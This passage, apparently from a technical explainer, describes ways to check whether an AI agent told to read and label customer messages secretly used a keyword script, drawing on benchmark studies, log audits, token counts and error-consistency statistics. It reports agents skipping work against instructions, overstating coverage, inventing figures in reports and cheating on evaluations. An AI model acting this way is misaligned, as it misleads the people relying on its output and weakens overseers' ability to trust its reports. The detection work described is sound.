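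Even if the 7.5-point lead is real and every code-only run used keywords, the keyword labels may not have been better than labels assigned by reading. The code could also answer the questions about users and dates exactly and count its labels without mistakes, advantages that direct reading lacked. The result is suggestive evidence that an agent with a keyword script can score higher than a model that reads, but it is little evidence about which one labels better.

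Errors are less likely to cancel in a second test, Oolong-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues built from the same kind of questions. The task is to list every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked at least one question about a location, and the score is F1 over the list of pairs. One wrong label can add many incorrect pairs. If 131 users meet the condition, there are 8,515 correct pairs, and wrongly including one more user adds 131 incorrect ones.

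On 20 of these tasks, each with about 32,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 with direct reading, 43.9 with code only and 58.0 with code and model calls. Qwen3-Coder scored 0.1, 17.3 and 23.1. The direct-reading scores are low mostly because a model can't write out thousands of pairs without code. The difference between the two code versions is more informative, and both models scored higher with model calls. But a list this short has only about 800 questions, which a code-only agent could print and read, so GPT-5 could have scored 43.9 without relying on keywords.

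### Two runs in the appendix

Zhang and colleagues describe two Oolong runs in detail, both by Qwen3-Coder with model calls. In the first, the model had to determine whether "description and abstract concept" was more or less common than "numeric value" among 3,182 questions. Its instructions were not to guess, estimate or approximate. The model printed the first ten lines, wrote functions that called a model to classify a question, and then ran a loop that kept two running counts. The loop stopped after 1,000 questions. A comment in the code gives "better accuracy" as the reason for going that far.

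The answer, "less common", was correct. A thousand questions are usually enough to tell which of two labels is more common, unless their counts are close. But the printed loop covered less than a third of the list, and a user who saw only the answer would have assumed the loop had covered all of it.

The second run was an Oolong-Pairs task with 787 questions. The model's code split the list into batches of about 100, sent each batch to a model with a description of the six categories, and saved the replies. It then picked out the 131 users who met the condition and built the full list of pairs. If the labels were right, this list was the correct answer. But the model repeated the whole process five times, then wrote out a new, incorrect answer instead of returning the saved list.

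The run that skipped two-thirds of the questions got full marks, while the run in which a model read all of them failed. A reader could not work out from either score which procedure had produced it.

Search patterns in an agent's code don't prove that it used a keyword shortcut either. The researchers often saw agents filter text with regular expressions even when they could call a model. In one run on a different benchmark, GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents for the winner of a beauty pageant at a local food festival. It looked for terms such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", then got the answer by having a model read the most promising passage.

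### One model call per item

A model that writes its own loop can stop it early, as Qwen3-Coder did. *LCM* (Lossless Context Management; Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent called Volt, in which the harness runs the loop instead of the model. Volt has a map operator, a tool that applies the same prompt to every item in a file. The model supplies the file, the prompt and the required format of the answers. The harness then sends each item to a model in a separate call, 16 at a time, checks the format of each reply, and retries if the format is wrong. It writes the results to another file, and the agent can count them with ordinary code.

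For the company, the prompt might be "Does this customer ask to cancel? Answer yes or no", and the harness would make 1,000 calls, so a model would receive every message. A bad prompt could still produce bad labels.

Ehrlich and Blackman compared Volt, an agent made by their employer, with Claude Code on TREC questions from Oolong, with inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model and could use the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for tasks such as labelling individual items. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Opus 4.6 without an agent averaged about 46 and scored below 20 on the longest inputs.

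Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Volt led at every length from 32,000 up, by as much as 12.6 points at 512,000. This would be expected if separate calls help most when the list is too long to handle in one piece.

This doesn't compare reading with keyword matching, though, because Claude Code could also have used Haiku to label the questions. According to Ehrlich and Blackman, Claude Code typically read the files from start to finish or wrote scripts to split and process them, but they don't say how those scripts labelled the questions. Volt also manages the model's memory differently, so the map operator may explain only part of the difference.

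### Labels from neither reading nor keywords

Ehrlich and Blackman also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the dataset. In one Claude Code run, the model reported, "All 3,182 questions matched perfectly against the labeled dataset," and gave the exact number of entity questions, 521. An agent that matches questions to a labelled dataset can answer without reading them or searching them for keywords.

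They attribute such answers to the model's memory of its training data. That may be right, but remembering the labels of 3,182 questions would be very difficult. The word "matched" would also fit an agent that had obtained a copy of the public dataset and used a program to compare the questions with it.

Ehrlich and Blackman excluded tasks in which the model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised the data. This widened Volt's lead over Claude Code from 2.3 points (74.3 against 72.0) to 4.5. Ehrlich and Blackman suggest that Volt is less prone to this recognition because each call contains a single question, which gives a model less to recognise. The exclusions can't have caught cases in which a model recognised the data without saying so, and when Opus 4.6 ran without an agent, there was no reasoning to check.

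An agent could score high on a public dataset because it recognizes the data, and such a score would be no evidence of how it would label new texts. The company doesn't have this problem with its own private messages.

### Later agents on Oolong

Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, report a result that seems more favorable to keywords. On 199 Oolong questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59.2 when given the full input, 64.4 with the method of Zhang and colleagues, and 71.8 with the coding agent Codex. They took these scores from a paper by Cao and colleagues, and they describe the Codex agent as using regular expressions to get an answer from each item.

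If that description is accurate, an agent using search patterns beat direct reading by more than 12 points, on four times as many questions as in the earlier test. But the comparison favored the agent, because GPT-5 accepts about 272,000 tokens and could not have read the full text at four of the thirteen lengths. The agent could also answer the questions about users and dates by counting.

The datasets may have helped too. The 199 questions come from Oolong's validation set, which covers two datasets, TREC and one with two labels. An example answer in the paper, "Label: spam", suggests that the second dataset is for detecting spam text messages. Many spam texts contain phrases like "claim code" and "txt" that people rarely use with friends, so a short word list could do well on them.

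Lumer and colleagues' agent writes a script that starts helper agents, each handling one item or a group of items. It scored 81.4 with GPT-5 (95 percent interval 76.0 to 86.5) and 89.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lumer and colleagues present this as the benefit of reasoning about each item instead of relying on patterns. That is plausible, but each helper is a full agent with its own search and programming tools, and they say that helpers can use regular expressions, reasoning or both. Starting a helper for every item therefore doesn't guarantee that a model judges every item. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the helpers ran. According to its main results, every run wrote a script to start them, but according to its discussion of failures, the main agent answered directly in a few runs.

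Searching by words did much worse on the other part of Oolong, which uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. The questions ask, for example, how many times the players rolled dice. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 run code and search for passages that share words with a query, in up to five steps. With one transcript, this setup scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the transcript directly, and with two, it scored 18 points lower.

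The transcripts show why word searches do poorly. In one passage, seven players each roll once, but the text is full of other numbers, and one player says "21" and then corrects it to 22. In another, a player takes back a move and rolls again, and the two rolls should count as one. The five-step limit probably also hurt performance, since some questions need dozens of details from all over a transcript.

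The most recent result comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026). *SWE-Pruner Pro* presents a way to shorten the output that agents get from their tools, and 280 Oolong questions were one of its tests. The agent's only tool was a command line. Before any shortening, it answered 81.7 percent of the questions correctly with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 92.4 percent with MiMo-V2-Flash. These scores aren't comparable with the others, because the researchers adapted Oolong for agents and gave no partial credit for numbers. They do show that an agent can do very well with only a command line. The agent could have printed the items and labelled them itself, or searched them for words, and either method could have produced these scores.

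## Checking the run's code, tool calls and token counts

A company that has the run record (the log of a run's prompts, code, tool calls and outputs) can usually tell how the labels were produced. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide such a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are easy to forget, but the company needs them because whether a keyword script is a fault depends on what the model was told to do.

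### Rerunning the code without a model

The strongest check is to run the saved code again where it can't reach a model. The company copies the script and the original messages.csv to a computer with no network connection and runs the script. It then compares the new labels with the delivered ones message by message, because the totals can match even when individual labels differ. If all 1,000 labels match, the code alone can produce them.

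| Result of the rerun | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All labels match, and the code contains only word rules | The script labelled the messages |
| All labels match, and the code contains or loads a list of labels | Something produced the list earlier, perhaps a model that read the messages |
| The code stops with a connection error | The code calls a model or another online service |
| Most labels match | The model changed some labels afterwards, or an earlier version of the script produced them |

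The second row is the most likely to mislead. A model might read all the messages in batches, judge them, and type its 1,000 answers into a program that only writes them to a file. That program uses no model when it runs, even though a model read every message. The 1,000 stored labels make it far longer than the keyword script, so it is easy to recognise. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, has a model audit the code for a similar trick, in which the program looks up answers by task ID. The auditor also checks for extra files that came with the code.

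The company should also check for extra files. Programs that call a model often save its replies to avoid paying for the same call twice, so a rerun would work offline by using the saved replies. Moving every file except the messages and the script out of the folder prevents this. If the labels are stored by message number, renumbering the messages also reveals this, because a keyword rule would still give each message its old label but a stored list would not.

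The saved files may not contain all the code. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a study of agents that carry out statistical analyses, distinguishes code an agent saves in a script from code it writes and runs directly in the command line. Only the log preserves the second kind. If the saved script gives different labels, the company should rerun the commands from the logged tool calls in their original order. The log may also explain a partial match. If the model printed 60 doubtful messages and corrected their labels by hand, the log will contain that step, and those 60 labels came from reading the messages. In one of the Claude Code sessions on news articles, Lee and colleagues found that the agent hadn't stored its intermediate results, so nobody could audit the analysis.

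A perfect match still leaves open whether the model read the messages. It could have read all 1,000 before it chose its five keywords.

### Tracing each message into a model's input

A model can't read a message that never enters its input, so token counts put a ceiling on how much of the file it read. Suppose that each message takes up 80 tokens when a program prints it with its number and date. All 1,000 then need 80,000 tokens of input. If the model's programs returned only 3,200 tokens of output to it during the whole run, and the messages had no other way in, it saw at most 40 of them, or 4 percent:

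3,200 / 80 = 40 and 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

This assumes that all messages are equally long. To find the strict maximum, the company can count how many of the shortest messages fit in 3,200 tokens. The text alone averages about 50 tokens per message, so a model that printed only the text, without numbers and dates, could have read about 64 messages of average length.

If the log contains the full text of every request to a model, the company can search for the messages themselves:

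```
seen = 0
for message in messages:
    if any(message in text for text in model_inputs):
        seen += 1
print(seen / len(messages))
```

The result is the share of messages that appeared in full in a model's input. The program needs some refining, because a one-word message such as "Cancel" would match by accident, and a log may store line breaks and quotation marks differently from the file. For the run that previewed five rows and then wrote a script, the share would be at most 0.005.

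*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for building agents, includes a record of a real run of this kind. GPT-5.4 Mini saw a preview of 25 texts, wrote a keyword classifier, and applied it to all 50, so half of the labels are for texts the model had not seen.

A run's total input is a poor substitute for this kind of count, because it usually includes the conversation again with each request. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, eight requests add up to 80,000 input tokens even without any customer messages. A usage report may also list the repeated tokens separately, as cached tokens, so a company that adds up only the uncached tokens could miss messages that were in the input. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and found that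 providers count tokens in different ways. Their own cost figures for one agent left out the discount for cached tokens, so a run's price is an even rougher guide than its total input.

The main conversation can also be short because other models did the reading. In Furgale and colleagues' framework, a model's code can start many helper agents at once and give each of them part of the data. The program sends the messages directly to the helpers, and the main model may receive only the totals. The company would therefore need a log of every model call. Kapoor and colleagues' harness keeps such a log and tags each call with its task. A thousand calls, each with one full message and a reply that matches the delivered label, would be very good evidence that the messages were read.

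Truncation causes the opposite error. A log may store everything a program printed, while the model received only part of it. For a list of 100 numbers, Furgale and colleagues' framework gives the model only the list's length and its first five and last five items, although the model's code can use all 100. The company should therefore count only what the harness sent to the model, not everything the program printed or loaded.

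A run that printed every message may still have used a script to label them. To find out, the company has to check where the labels first appear in the log. If a model judged the messages, the labels are in text that a model wrote, either in the main run or in replies to separate calls. If the labels first appear in a file that a script produced, and no model call supplied them, the script assigned them.

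### Searching the code for word rules

If the code no longer runs, the company can still read it, and a text search shows where to start.

| What to look for | How it may appear | A harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | `keywords = ["cancel", "refund"]` | Choosing which messages a model reads first |
| Regular expressions | `re.search`, `str.contains` | Finding "yes" or "no" in a model's reply |
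| Default labels | `else: label = "other"` | A placeholder that a model's answer later replaces |
| Ready-made sentiment dictionaries | `SentimentIntensityAnalyzer` | A baseline to compare with the model's labels |

The last of these belongs to VADER, a Python tool that scores sentiment mainly from a list of rated words. It wouldn't identify cancellations, but a script could use it to label messages as positive or negative without containing a word list itself.

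Many matches will be false alarms, as the right-hand column suggests. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to different models, used a regular expression on a model's name to decide whether the model could reason at length. A search would flag that line, although it has nothing to do with labelling. It would also flag the scoring programs that Ma and colleagues wrote for DataAgentBench, because those programs search each response for the correct answer.

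The company can trace the delivered labels back through the code. It starts at the last line that wrote to the label column, then finds the line that supplied the value, and continues until it reaches either a word rule or a model's reply. Searching for the label names helps, because code that writes "asks to cancel" into a file will usually contain that phrase, even if the script calls its word list "signals" instead of "keywords".

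Default labels need the closest attention because they can hide messages that the model never classified. A program might send each message to a model and assign "other" whenever a call fails. Kapoor and colleagues warn that agents can hit a provider's limit on requests and fail without reporting it. If 300 of the company's calls failed this way, about 30 cancellations would be labelled "other". A refusal could also be labelled "other" if the program assigns that label whenever it doesn't find "yes" in the reply. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's audit of 6,390 logs, which found a model that had used the tool for submitting answers to refuse roughly 30 percent of its tasks.

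The same searches work across many runs. *Taxi* keeps the full text of every step, on the grounds that similar things tend to appear in the same phrases. A company with such an archive could list every run whose code contains a word list and whose final report contains the phrase "read each message".

### Having another model review the logs

Someone with thousands of logs can give each one to a language model with a written description of what to look for. Kapoor and colleagues did this for 1,634 logs from three benchmarks, using a tool called Docent with GPT-5 as the reviewer. The review found eight cases in which web-browsing agents found the answer to a test question online, in a public copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In at least two of these, the agent kept working without using the answer, so a log can show a shortcut that the agent didn't take. Other agents wrote plausible values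 into their code to pass tests. Another agent was supposed to run a program and read an axis label off the resulting figure, but searched the code for the label instead.

Kapoor and colleagues checked some of the flagged runs by hand. In three samples of 31 to 49 runs, 87 to 100 percent of the flags were correct. But these flags were about whether agents had followed instructions or verified their results, not whether they had cheated, and the researchers didn't measure how many cases the reviewer missed.

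*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) measures how often its detector, HackDetect, misses copied answers. HackDetect uses GPT-5.5 to find runs in which an agent copied an answer from a source instead of working it out. In a set of 53 hand-labelled runs, it caught 29 of the 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. The other three runs were outside its scope. Its precision was 0.94 (29/31) and its recall was 0.76 (29/38).

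The high precision depends on most of these runs being copies. If only 50 of 1,000 runs used a shortcut and the detector made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 38 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 158 of the other 950. Only about one flag in five would be correct. Twelve genuine runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, and the true rate could be much lower. Precision will still fall as shortcuts become rarer, so it makes sense to read the flagged logs before acting on them.

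Reviewers do worse when they have to identify the exact command. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests this with HackBench, which uses 169 logs, some made by inserting a shortcut into a real run. Four leading models had average F1 scores of 51 to 53 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69 percent of the offending commands in an average run, but only 55 percent of its flags were correct.

Adding a second model as a reviewer may not help much, because two models can agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6 percent of its runs. On 23 runs where the two models agreed and a person had also given a clear verdict, the models matched the person on only 18. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult runs, so this isn't an overall error rate.

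The human verdicts aren't perfectly reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty tasks, rather than shortcuts, in a customer-service benchmark. Judged against the researchers' own review, GPT-5 found 92 percent of the faulty tasks, with about a third of its flags wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96 percent, with about a quarter wrong. But a team at Amazon reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the researchers on only 41.

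Narrower questions should make the reviewer's job easier. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that checks logs against the prompt's instructions, and reports that the tool is most reliable for procedural rules whose violations are directly visible in the log. Kirgis and colleagues recommend replacing questions like "did the agent cheat?" with a list of specific conditions, and testing the list on hand-labelled logs that were not used to write it. The company could ask whether the instruction required reading, whether every message entered a model's input, whether code assigned the labels without a model call, and whether the final report disclosed this. A run counts as an undisclosed shortcut only if the answers to the first and third questions are "yes" and the answer to the last is "no".

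The reviewer also needs the complete log. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested a tool that looks for faulty tasks in two scientific benchmarks. On one benchmark, adding the agents' full programs raised one model's recall from 83.3 to 91.7 percent. On the other, the tool received only the agents' own summaries of their work, and the benefit varied by model.

### Why the model's own account is weaker evidence

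Asking the model whether it read every message, or reading the reasoning it wrote along the way, would be easier than checking the code, tool calls and token counts. Researchers have tested how far such accounts can be trusted, mostly with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then with one that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

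In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the answer was always "(A)". This made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 more likely to answer "(A)" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test, giving hints to models that reason at length before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

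How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, models are least likely to mention the shortcuts that seem to help.

Whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint also depends on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 models with identical cues placed either in the user's message or in a tool's output. In 12 of them, the reasoning mentioned an implicit cue in the user's message more often than an explicit one in a tool's output. More reasoning effort made two of the models mention cues more often but didn't eliminate the difference. Labelling agents often learn about the messages only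 through tool output, so their reasoning may be less likely to mention the cues they use.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, against the usual reading of these tests, that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it. Searching the reasoning for the hint's words can therefore miss a hint the model used or flag one it didn't use.

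Nobody can directly observe a hint influencing an answer inside the model, but a keyword script is a visible action, so the company needs the model's explanation less. A remark such as "keywords will be faster" next to the script is still useful, because it suggests that the model chose the shortcut and wasn't forced into it. But if the model claims to have read every message and the log shows that only five of them entered a model's input, the log is better evidence than the claim.

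Figures in the final report need checking against the tool outputs too. In another of Lee and colleagues' sessions, the agent wrote in its status report that the news articles mentioned Anthony Fauci 156 times and Kamala Harris 132 times, but it had made up both numbers.

### How shortcut runs change a score

If the runs are part of a test, someone has to decide how to count the ones that used a shortcut. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example in June 2026 from its measurement of the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

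| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and the runs are the same. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a time horizon this high, which is why the interval became so wide.

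The company would have the same problem if it tested a model on 20 labelling jobs. Suppose the model reads the texts in 12 jobs and reaches the required F1 in 8 of them. In the other 8 jobs, it uses an undisclosed keyword script and reaches the required F1 in 6. Its success rate is 40 percent (8/20) if all the script jobs count as failures, 67 percent (8/12) if they are excluded, and 70 percent (14/20) if the 6 that reached the required F1 count as successes.

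Some people would choose the last figure because they think a result counts however the agent got it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the conditions. If the company only needs labels for messages that people have already checked, a script that matches the gold labels is good enough. But if it wants to know how well the model will read next month's messages, the six successful scripts are almost no evidence, and counting them as failures at least penalises the model for ignoring the instruction. Publishing the number of shortcut runs and their results alongside the score would let readers work out the other two figures.

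## Inferring the procedure from the labels alone

Sometimes there is no run record, because a supplier may deliver only a file of labels or someone may have deleted the log. Suppose the company has its 1,000 messages, the gold labels and a set of labels that it suspects was produced by a keyword script. The suspect labels are 95.0 percent accurate, and the company's own keyword rule scores 95.1 percent.

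The similar scores are weak evidence that the model relies on the keyword, because many different procedures could get about 50 messages wrong. The evidence would be much stronger if the model and the keyword search got the same messages wrong. There is no obvious reason for a model that uses the meaning of the whole message to miss "Please close everything on my side" and also flag "Please don't cancel my plan", but a search for "cancel" will do both.

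### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes called error consistency, which they used to compare people with image-recognition networks. It starts with the observed agreement, the share of items that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Two accurate classifiers agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure also needs the agreement expected by chance. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, this is

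expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This is Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each label is right instead of to the labels themselves. It is 1 if both classifiers get exactly the same items wrong, 0 if they share as many errors as chance would produce, and negative if they share fewer.

The keyword rule makes 49 errors. The table compares it with the suspect run and with the reader from the earlier comparison.

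| | Suspect run | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 77 |
| Errors shared with the rule | 48 | 5 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Observed agreement | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Expected agreement | 0.906 | 0.882 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.97 | 0.02 |

For the suspect run, κ is (0.997 − 0.906) / (1 − 0.906), or 0.97. The reader agrees with the rule on 88.4 percent of the messages, only slightly more than the 88.2 percent expected by chance.

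In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) consider a classifier that copies another's answer some of the time and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers copied. The suspect run and the rule have almost the same accuracy, so their κ is what the company would see if the run had copied about 97 percent of its answers from the rule.

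κ can't reach 1 when two classifiers differ in accuracy. The reader makes 28 more errors than the rule, so even if it had made all 49 of the rule's errors, κ would have been only 0.76. A low κ between a good and a bad classifier may therefore partly reflect their difference in accuracy. That difference doesn't matter much here, because the actual κ of 0.02 is far below 0.76.

Klein and colleagues also recommend a confidence interval, which the company can get by resampling its 1,000 messages. It draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, recalculates κ, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results would run from roughly 0.93 to 1 for the suspect run and from −0.05 to 0.09 for the reader, so chance can't explain the difference.

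Smaller or easier datasets give less certain results. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 items and classifiers that are about 75 percent accurate, and no more than 90 percent. The company has enough messages, but both of its classifiers are more than 90 percent accurate. If each had made only five errors, sharing one more of them would have raised κ from 0.6 to 0.8. If either had made no errors, κ would have been uninformative.

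Error consistency counts two classifiers as agreeing on an item when both get it wrong. With two labels, they must have given the same wrong answer, but with more labels their wrong answers can differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version for language models that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It gives the same result as the original when there are two labels and each classifier simply picks one.

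### Why unrelated methods share mistakes

On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. They took the low values as evidence that people and networks use different strategies. High values are harder to interpret because different methods can produce the same output. Their example is two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same list. In another test, two networks with different designs reached a κ of 0.79, although neither had copied the other.

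*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, describes κ as a measure of whether two observers find the same items difficult. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.49, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. There is no fixed value of κ above which two classifiers must be using the same procedure.

Rare positives can also raise κ. Suppose a cautious model reads every message and, like the rule, finds 60 of the 100 cancellations and wrongly flags 9 other messages, but which cancellations it finds is unrelated to the rule's words. On average, it would still miss 16 of the 40 cancellations that the rule misses, which gives a κ of about 0.29. Both procedures make most of their errors on a small group of messages, so they share more errors than the formula's chance estimate. Calculating κ separately for the cancellations and the other messages removes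 this effect.

Wrong gold labels have a similar effect. Suppose two models each make 30 genuine errors, unrelated to each other's, and both correctly classify 20 messages whose gold labels are wrong. Scored against the gold labels, each model has 50 errors, and they share about 21 of them, for a κ of 0.39. A person should therefore reread the shared errors before the company treats them as mistakes.

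Language models answering the same questions also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

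The overlap can be even larger on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, because the models were so often wrong on the same questions.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22 percent of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Chance can't explain this agreement, but the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. The answers alone suggest that the models are related but don't show how.

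The company therefore needs to compare the suspect run with models that read the messages, as well as with the keyword rule. It can have two or three models read the messages in separate calls and calculate κ between each model and the suspect run. A run that shares most of its mistakes with the rule and few with any of these models is much more suspicious than one that shares many with the rule and all the models.

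### Fitting a rule to the run's labels

To calculate κ, the company needs a keyword rule to compare with the labels, and it usually has to guess which words a script searched for. The guess doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the run used the five patterns and the company guessed only three. If that shorter list found 50 of the same 60 cancellations and raised 8 of the same 9 false alarms, κ would still be about 0.89. But a script that searched for quite different words could go unnoticed. Trying many lists and keeping the best match would also inflate κ, as it inflates a rule's accuracy.

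A systematic way to guess a classifier's procedure is to fit a surrogate rule, which means training a simple model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, on the classifier's outputs instead of on the gold labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general method, which is at least as old as TREPAN, a 1995 program that extracted decision trees from neural networks.

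The company can start by recording which words and short phrases each message contains. It then fits a short decision tree to the run's labels for 800 messages and uses the tree to predict the run's labels for the other 200. Repeating this with five different sets of 200 gives every message a prediction from a tree that was fitted without it. If the five-pattern script produced the labels, a good tree would look like this:

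```
contains "cancel"?             yes -> asks to cancel
contains "refund"?             yes -> asks to cancel
contains "unsubscribe"?        yes -> asks to cancel
contains "terminate"?          yes -> asks to cancel
contains "close my account"?   yes -> asks to cancel
none of these                      -> other
```

The tree must be able to test parts of words, or it will need separate questions for "cancelled" and "cancelling". It may miss a pattern that occurs in only two or three messages, so the match could be imperfect even for a real script. The fit doesn't use gold labels, so the company can include every message the run labelled, even those nobody has checked.

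If the run flagged 69 messages, a tree that always answered "other" would match 93.1 percent of the run's labels, so the company should measure fit with Cohen's kappa rather than raw agreement.

### How well word rules imitate a model that reads

A close fit between a word rule and the labels means little unless we know how closely such a rule can imitate a reader. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model separately for each of six two-label tasks, then fitted rules to its labels. One kind of rule could use only the presence or absence of 16 words, each with its own weight. The table shows the percentage of the model's labels that this kind of rule reproduced on new texts.

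| Task | Always the most common label | 16-word rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 50.0 | 92.3 |
| Formal or informal style | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 52.2 | 69.8 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 |
| Sentiment of short texts | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| Toxic comments | 57.2 | 61.0 |

If a word rule reproduced 92 percent of a run's labels, that would be a strong reason for suspicion on the toxic comments task but not on the spam task. Longer lists helped only a little. On the five tasks other than sarcasm, doubling the list to 32 words raised the average from 72.8 to 74.6 percent.

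Gao and colleagues also looked at the 281 texts on which the model's label differed from the gold label. The word rules gave the model's label on 50.9 percent of these, about as often as a coin toss would. Agreement on errors is a better test than overall agreement, because a rule can match a classifier's correct labels just by being fairly accurate itself. If a tree fitted to the suspect run reproduced 45 of the run's 50 errors on messages left out of the fit, the company would have much better reason to suspect a word search.

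These figures come from small models trained on labelled examples, so a large model working from a prompt might be easier or harder to imitate. The company can find out by fitting the same kind of tree to labels from a comparison run in which it knows the model read the messages, preferably with the same model and prompt. If the tree's kappa were 0.95 with the suspect run and 0.55 with the comparison run, the messages themselves couldn't explain the gap. If kappa were 0.95 with both, the fit would be no evidence of a script.

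When texts are easy to classify, keywords and a language model are both likely to fit the labels closely. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared keywords with a language model for labelling paragraphs in summaries of a central bank's talks with firms. Both were highly accurate, which the study attributes to clean texts written to a template. Two methods that are nearly always right will give mostly the same labels, so each will be easy to imitate with the other.

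The comparison run is even more important with a better rule-fitting method. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write one rule at a time from a sample of labelled examples, then give more weight to the examples that the existing rules fail to explain. On five sets of spam messages and reviews, the rules made fewer errors than an older rule learner and the best tree learner in the paper's tests. The rules can use regular expressions, so the method could recover patterns such as "close my account" that a tree of single words would miss. But Kumar and colleagues attribute much of its success to the model's background knowledge. A model that knows how people cancel subscriptions could write rules that imitate a careful reader quite well.

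The surrogate also has to be limited to words. *Learning to Explain* (2025) fitted surrogates to four language models using typical examples instead of keywords, and these surrogates predicted the models' labels with an average accuracy of 89.6 percent. A good fit from that kind of surrogate is not evidence for or against keyword matching.

A word rule can fit the labels closely even if the run didn't search for those words. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) used measured features of essays to imitate a language model that grades them, and reproduced 81 to 95 percent of the variation in its scores. The grading model took the essays as input and didn't calculate its scores from those features. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can stand in for closed ones, found that two models can make matching predictions without relying on the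 same parts of the input.

The mismatches may matter more than the overall fit. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a surrogate can closely imitate a network that predicts numbers while losing whatever made the network better than a simple model. Likewise, a tree could match a reader on 950 easy messages and fail on the 50 that require reading. The company should check those 50 before drawing conclusions from the 950.

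### Signs in the pattern of errors

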